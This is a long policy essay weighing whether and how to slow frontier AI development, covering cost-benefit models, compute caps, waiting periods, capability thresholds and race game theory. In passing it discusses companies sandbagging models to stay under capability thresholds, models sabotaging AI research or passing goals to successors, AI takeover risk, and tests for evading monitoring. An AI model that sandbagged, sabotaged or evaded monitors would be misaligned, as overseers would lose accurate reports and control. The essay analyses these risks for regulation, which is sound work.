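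Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips as well as training. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would address the causes of the overhang by covering computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, but it would be far more sweeping than a ban on training alone. A less drastic remedy would be to raise the training limit in steps when the pause ends. That needs a regulator who can still refuse larger training runs after the pause has officially ended, when every lab has idle chips and a reason to use them.

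### Lost momentum

Other critics fear that a pause would never really end. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends only on Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Wolajacy considers this a disaster because they believe never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

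AI research slumped in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and recovered both times. Today's companies also have products to sell, and in Irving's version of a pause many of their researchers would move to work on those. Investors who had paid for growth would still lose money, perhaps a lot. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) observes that the resources now going into AI "would not otherwise sit idle". This suggests that electricians, for example, could find other work, but a pause would still delay superintelligence for people who want it soon.

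The objection about momentum does not fit well with the one about overhang. Chips pile up only if companies keep buying them, and companies would buy far fewer if their investors had pulled out. Either could happen after a pause, but probably not both at full strength. If investment did collapse and left only Moore's law to drive progress, AI would advance slowly afterwards, which is what many supporters of a pause want.

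### When a delay pays for itself

These costs and benefits fit into a simple rule. A delay is worth having if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens > benefits forgone by waiting.

These invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose a year of life for everyone on Earth is worth 1 point now and would be worth 2 with successful AI. Launching the AI today has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Two more years of safety work would reduce that chance to 7%, but people would miss the 2 extra points they could have enjoyed during those years.

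If only people alive today count, and they have 40 years left on average, a catastrophe destroys 40 years at 2 points each, or 80 points. Reducing its probability by 3 percentage points is worth 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2 points lost by delaying. The gain and loss are equal if the probability falls by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks that two years of research would reduce the risk by only 1 percentage point should launch now.

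If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the loss from a catastrophe shrinks to about 46 points, because most of what it would destroy lies decades away. The delay is then no longer worthwhile. Counting future generations for a thousand years makes the delay look very worthwhile, unless discounting reduces the value of their lives to almost nothing.

| Whose lives count | Yearly discount | Loss in a catastrophe | Value of cutting the risk by 3 points | Cost of two years' delay | Does the delay pay? |
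|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | None | 80 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Yes, just |
| People alive today | 3% | 46 | 1.4 | 1.9 | No |
| Everyone for 1,000 years | None | 2,000 | 60 | 2.0 | Yes, easily |
| Everyone for 1,000 years | 3% | 67 | 2.0 | 1.9 | About even |

The rule treats the 10% as fixed. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair warning about the 10%, but it makes the second number more important. A delay in which nobody does anything useful has drawbacks but no benefit, as Patel argues.

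### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He begins with a choice between launching it immediately and never launching it, and counts only the people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

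(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall, so it is not advice to take such a gamble. In his later models, Bostrom looks for the best time to launch when safety work gradually lowers the risk but people go on dying in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

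In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps another year of good progress, and then diminishing returns. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, provided that whoever is in charge is willing to act on a failure.

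Dickens (2026) raises a practical objection to waiting in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. Once a company's model can do its researchers' jobs, the company and its rivals have far more to gain from continuing than they do today. Bostrom assumes that leaders may be more careful by then, which would make a pause easier.

His timing models also greatly exaggerate the harm of a delay of two or three years. They assume that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than a third of that. The error matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

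In Bostrom's basic model, unlike in the example above, a higher discount rate favours waiting. The main benefit of superintelligence in the model is centuries of extra life, most of it far in the future, so people who discount the future more are less eager to gamble for it. The effect can reverse if AI would also make life much better straight away, because an impatient person wants the better life now. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten.

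*Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent". The narrow scope of Bostrom's paper is a better reason to resist its conclusion than its arithmetic is. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and he acknowledges that his 2003 work shows very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay reduces extinction risk. Even people who care only about the living may care about more than their own lifespans. Most parents would not accept a high chance of their children dying in return for a small chance of living for centuries with them.

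People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that someone who is old, ill or poor has more reason to want an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable.

### Jones's gamble

Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". Society should continue as long as

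value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by the 1% yearly risk, or 10. Society should therefore use the AI until people are rich enough that the left side reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the right side is 5, which the left side already exceeds, so society should stop at once.

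How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, extra money still matters a good deal as people get richer, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each extra dollar loses its value faster, and society should run the AI for only four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

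Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and asks for the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

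When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify a larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction, since both are chances of dying. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction to more than a quarter.

In this model, counting future generations more heavily can favour either caution or risk, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, since future people would live longer too. This result comes partly from holding the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example that fixes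 the number of births instead, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 50%.

Both models compare using AI with doing without it, so neither covers a temporary pause. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to do his calculation once the risk cannot fall any further. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results, and the corrected version finds that some pause is best in certain cases where the original found it best not to pause.

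### The precautionary principle

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, and informed people disagree enormously about it. The precautionary principle is a way of deciding without that number. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid a risky activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute comes close to the strong form in its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

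The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle, most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that inaction carries risks too, so a principle that forbids every serious risk also forbids doing nothing, and therefore gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to AI when he writes that there is no "risk-free baseline", since people die every day that superintelligence does not arrive.

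This is a good objection to the strong principle, but Sunstein still defended a narrower rule for cases when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. He insisted that the cost of precautions counts even then. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a similar limit in 2006. He argued that it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case when there are no reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk.

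AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about the third, and Jones's results help explain why. If AI's main benefit is more wealth for people who are already comfortable, it is reasonable not to care much about getting it a few years sooner. That position is much harder to defend to someone with a fatal illness that AI might help treat.

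## What a slowdown would limit: compute, waiting periods or capabilities

A legislature that wants to buy time for safety research must decide what to restrict. It could limit the compute used to train a model, the share of a company's compute used for research, how soon a new model may help build the next one, or how capable a model may become before its safeguards catch up. It could also order companies to stop improving their models but let them keep selling existing ones. All of these rules depend on measurement, and companies with billions of dollars at stake will look for ways to keep the measurements under the limit while continuing their research.

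### Training compute

Training compute is fairly easy to count. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. Outsiders who know a model's size can roughly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed in training.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Lindsey likens to the Red Flag Act, would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. Crossing that threshold would not in itself have barred a model, but the developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A pause could use a similar threshold as an upper limit, which is roughly what the 2023 letter did when it named GPT-4.

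In January 2025, four months after the governor vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built it from a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and had processed 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 3% of the Californian threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a lower line, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and R1 took only a third of that. Nobody has shown that R1 was dangerous, so missing it would not prove that the bill had failed. But a model close to the frontier had come in far below the line in the same month that the bill would have taken effect.

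The evidence from 2026 is worse for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Most evidently still stayed below it, though a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's wording leaves room for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

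A company could stay under a compute limit on paper in several ways. It could train a small model on the outputs of a large one and count only the small one's training. It could stop training just short of the limit, rename the model and start a new count. Or it could improve the model in ways the limit doesn't count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most AI laws were written on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning when they answer a question. A limit on training does not cover that reasoning, because it happens after training.

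Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by counting more of the compute used to develop a model. But backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. So most of those Claude models would have stayed under a 10²⁶ limit even with a broad definition of training.

### How a fixed limit ages

Developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In one example, where the fall was much faster than average, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

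That example is about the price of using a model, and the compute needed to train one may fall more slowly. A commenter under backslashN's post guesses that new training methods in 2026 made each unit of compute about three times as effective. The table shows, at both rates, how much training compute a developer would need to match a model that was exactly at the limit when the law took effect.

| Years after the law takes effect | Compute needed if it falls 13-fold a year | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year |
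|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for the same ability falls to 3%, where R1 stood, in about 16 months. At the slower rate, this takes a little over three years, and many laws go longer than that without an amendment.

The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 would also have become outdated. If training costs fell 13-fold a year, a model that cost $100 million in the first year would cost $7.7 million in the second and $46,000 in the fourth. The bill covered only models that exceeded both the cost and compute thresholds, so cheaper chips alone could have exempted a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill's sponsors foresaw part of this problem and would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold.

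Lowering the limit to keep up would, within three years, extend the rule to universities and small companies, which a high threshold is meant to leave alone. At 13-fold a year, the agency would have to cut the limit by about 19% every month, and after three years it would be roughly a seventh of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Compute thresholds suit a short pause much better than a permanent ban, because over time a regulator has to either keep the limit high and let once-frontier abilities spread, or lower it and regulate thousands of people.

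### Stopping improvement while models stay in service

A government could avoid choosing a numerical limit by stopping all work on better models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared about a week after the July letter, suggests making companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference). Inspectors would not have to judge whether a training run was too large, because every training run would be illegal. Chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. Chatbots and coding assistants would keep working, and the companies would keep earning money from them.

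Training would stop on the government's order and stay stopped until the government had rules that allowed it to resume. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose something like this with very little preparation, and treats it as a stopgap.

Even a company that obeyed the rule would make some progress. Its researchers could still think of better algorithms and more efficient ways to run models. If it expected the stop, it could have its models write huge amounts of training data beforehand for later use. It could also sell inference to a friendly firm that would use the model to generate data and hand it back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or to train on their customers' data. These bans are important because the rule lets companies use their chips only to serve customers.

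### Caps on research compute

A less drastic rule would leave some compute for research. The AI Futures Project's version would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for making models more capable. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile from roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI. Companies are unlikely to test this, so a regulator would need another sign that the point had been reached.

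Most AI research helps with both safety and capabilities, and a company could easily describe one as the other. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share, including the code. A company that used the share for ordinary product research would then be paying for work that also helped its competitors. But companies would also have a reason to keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, since anything they used might leak, and the experiments would be less relevant without them. For this reason the group would start with a safety share of only about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

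*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for the compute it uses to improve capabilities. The company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the person or program responsible, and the code or data involved. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the result, though how well this would work is mostly a question of verification. In the paper's example, a cap reduces the share of compute a company uses for capabilities from 66% to 20%.

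Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, but admit that a crisp definition is hard. They worry most about companies labelling capabilities research as something else or using somebody else's compute. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at around 6% even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, the error would be tolerable under a 20% cap, but under a 5% cap it would let a company more than double its capabilities research.

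A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. Cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute leaves less than a third of the compute used for research before. But if the company's total compute doubles every year, research compute returns to its original amount after about 21 months, and better algorithms would make up for the cut even sooner. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap total compute.

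### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones. The wait would apply only to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", in the wording Lifland quotes, and an agency could make it much longer. The company could test the model during the wait, and its researchers could keep using older ones. The AI Futures Project had suggested a similar rule in the summer, with a wait of about nine months.

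A waiting period before companies can use a new model for AI research is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or try to pass on its own goals to its successor. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would often release models to the public before using them for research, so people outside the companies would learn about new abilities sooner. People who doubt that AI helps much with AI research may find a waiting period easier to accept than a compute cap, because they would expect it to slow progress very little.

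Companies would have many ways to cheat on a waiting period, or to comply in a way that changes nothing. They often keep training a model after the first usable version exists, so they can partly choose when to call it finished. A lab could begin the waiting period with an early version and keep improving it until the period ended. It could release many small updates, none of them significantly more capable than the last. Or it could use the new model for safety research, if the law allowed that, and apply what it learned to other work. Auditors would have to review the model's activity and judge which of it was AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, and would drop the exceptions for safety work if companies abused them.

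Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that the company might lengthen the wait. Two weeks is too short for thorough testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and 14 days include only ten business days. Sixty to 90 days would be enough.

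### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If companies adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout this period, the delays would be about 2 weeks and 4 weeks. A wait thus delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by a little under twice that. If a nine-month wait followed the same pattern, which is far from certain, it would delay the first by about nine months and the second by well over a year.

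These are median estimates from very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland calls both assumptions generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a real law would probably have a smaller effect. The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up research, which people disagree about.

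Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this pushes dangerous capabilities back by only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research, so it will start training with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time.

The delay lasted only three days, but Anthropic also used it to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It has promised to wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. A short delay used to fix security problems may well be more useful than a longer one in which nobody fixes anything, though the figure of 18,000 means little unless we know how serious the problems were.

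### Defining recursive self-improvement in law

A law that banned recursive self-improvement would have to define it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". A company could get around a ban based on that definition by having one employee approve each step. Regulators would also be late to stop a system if they waited until it clearly met the definition.

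A broad definition, by contrast, would prohibit too much. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters training data. A ban on using AI to improve AI would outlaw both, along with most of the programming Claude now does at Anthropic. Amodei calls recursive self-improvement a "broad spectrum" and wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere along it.

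The waiting period would bar the newest model from helping to improve future models for a set time, so lawmakers would not have to decide how much automation is too much. They would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities" and what counts as improving a future model. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to fix a fault in the company's billing software, and the repair might free up chips for research. Hardly anyone would call that self-improvement, but it would help the next model a little, and lawyers will find many cases that are harder to classify.

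### Capability thresholds

Amodei also wants limits on what models can do. The basic method comes from the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such policies. A company names an ability that worries it, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, and decides what level would be dangerous. It tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches that level, the company must have stronger security and safeguards in place before using or releasing it, and in some cases before training it further.

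A capability threshold does not go out of date, as a limit on compute does, when training becomes more efficient. A model that can help make a weapon crosses the threshold whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or a thousandth of that. But companies can reach the threshold sooner than anyone planned for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A regulator who had expected companies to reach a threshold in four years might then have had only about two years to prepare.

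The easiest way for a company to stay under a capability threshold is to test its model badly, by choosing easy tests or giving the model too little time and too few tools. It can also train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect sandbagging by training the model further on the tasks in question and by checking the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail. A company that writes its own policy can also revise the threshold as its models approach it. Test scores can't settle whether the new safeguards are good enough, so someone has to judge that.

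The AI Futures Project has also described a more ambitious version that sets a ceiling on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require each company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. The group arrives at that figure by supposing that three companies take 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. That makes 54 company-months. At 1% each, the total risk is

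1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%,

close to the 40% that it thinks the United States could achieve by acting alone, compared with 75% at full speed. The AI Futures Project itself calls this ceiling "enormously high", and contrasts it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk when progress takes longer. In the example, if the rule slowed the companies so that the same progress took 30 months, each could run a 1% risk 30 times, and the total would rise to about 60%. A budget for the whole period, or a limit on each new step in capability, would not penalize companies for taking longer.

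### Compute caps against capability thresholds

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but thinks caps on research compute are the more promising way to control the pace of AI development.

Much of the case for thresholds appears in the AI Futures Project's proposals from the summer. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally, so it gives them no reason to be careful. Under a threshold or a risk ceiling, a company that invents better safeguards can move faster, and one that catches its model misbehaving has to deal with that model. A constant cap also provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would much prefer that time later, when the danger is greater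 and stronger models could help with safety research. At that point, it considered a well-run risk ceiling the best system.

The same group has since argued against setting the pace this way for now, and the practical objections are strong. Nobody has an established method for estimating the probability of an AI takeover. Companies would press the assessors for favourable answers, and an official who wanted to punish a particular company could call its model too risky with little proof. With a cap on research compute, an auditor can count how many chips a company used. If someone bribes an inspector to ignore a breach of the cap, others may still find it in the logs, whereas a corrupt judgement about risk can look just like an honest one.

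A cap is the better rule to start with because it depends least on a science that does not exist yet. But a company could stay within its 5% and still build something dangerous, and a government with only a cap could do nothing about it. Governments should therefore use thresholds as well. The two would work reasonably well together, with the cap setting the ordinary pace and the thresholds stopping particular models.

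### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman took the idea of measuring progress by perplexity from Pachocki, who had proposed it on 22 November. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two would lower its perplexity to 2.

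Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each limit tied to a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He published OpenAI's figures as a starting point. A limit on loss would not become outdated as a compute limit does, because loss reflects better methods as well as more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss much better than compute alone, though they were unsure it was exactly the right measure. A company also knows the loss during pretraining, so it could stop before the model was finished.

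On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, which Faisal reports along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

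| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from tests under differing conditions, but 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 is a large gap to attribute to test conditions.

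Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, changes to the training method could raise the figure without making the model any weaker. Keeping the test text secret, the usual protection against cheating, would not help much, because it stops companies from getting a better score than they deserve, and these companies would want a worse one.

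Another objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that do things nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes Anthropic's point that companies could spend the time between limits finding better ways to train.

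Comparing companies would also be difficult because each measures loss on its own data. A loss of 0.90 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.90 at Anthropic, so a shared limit would need a shared test. It is also unclear how loss currently relates to capability. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. The lower loss may not yet be improving what the models can do, in which case a limit based on loss would come too early. Or the tests may not measure some of the improvement, in which case the limit would be a useful warning.

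These are good arguments against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" as well. Kaplan would add an overall capability score taken after all training is done, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR has already produced an estimate of that speedup. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a finding that depended on internal data Anthropic let it see.

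## Whether one company or one country can slow down alone

A cap or a waiting period slows only the companies that have to obey it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories of the July letter believed that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down by itself. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the chief executives who endorsed pacing had named a model they would delay. Anthropic has since delayed one, so a company can slow down a little alone, but stopping for a year while rivals carry on is much harder.

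An American law would solve this problem among American companies by binding them all at once, but the United States would still face the same problem in its race with China.

### When racing is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, models the race as a simple game. Two countries each choose either a normal pace or a faster one that skimps on safety. The country that builds AGI first wins a large prize, and the other gets a smaller benefit. If either country rushes, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

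Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other rushes has a one-in-four chance of winning. These numbers are invented. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by only 1, the average results are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China keeps to the normal pace | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to the normal pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
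| US rushes | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by rushing whether China keeps to the normal pace (a payoff of 7 instead of 6) or rushes too (5 instead of 3). China faces the same choice, so both rush and get 5, although both could have had 6 by keeping to the normal pace. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

Now suppose the danger costs each country 4.

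| | China keeps to the normal pace | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to the normal pace | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US rushes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Rushing is still better if the other country rushes, but each now prefers to hold back if the other does. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. An agreement can hold here, provided each side believes that the other will keep it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

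Suppose two companies or countries are racing to build AGI, and each has an even chance of winning if both rush. If one rushes, the other does better by rushing too when the resulting increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing, is greater than the expected harm from the danger of rushing. The increase is one half minus its chance of winning at the normal pace against a rival that rushes.

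In the example, the left side is ¼ × 8 = 2, so a danger of 1 is too small to change anyone's mind, but a danger of 4 is large enough.

In this model neither country wants to hold back alone, because if either one rushes, both face the full danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a country that pauses at least removes the danger from its own programme. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that a government that fears catastrophe enough will pause even while its rival races. If the governments are less afraid, either both pause, which requires them to trust each other, or the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. When the race is almost level and both governments fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues,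 two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, concede that there is little room for a moratorium at present.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind also led real people to choose unsafe development when they played a simplified AI race.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the AI race between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call it a trust dilemma, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify a race should also expect the race to risk a great-power war and a loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give the most economic growth. Which model fits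 depends on how dangerous the two governments believe the race to be.

Governments also get to choose more than once, and Abraham and colleagues model this by letting countries decide again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if each country threatens to rush in every later round once the other rushes, and if both do better before AGI arrives by holding back together than by rushing together. Governments have a reason to negotiate early, because the threat works best when AGI is probably many rounds away and the first country to rush has more to lose.

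### More racers and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams also differ in their enmity, or how much they mind losing to a rival. A team with full enmity sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

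The formulas give these chances of disaster if the most skilled possible team could take every precaution and still outscore an unskilled team that took none.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
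| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

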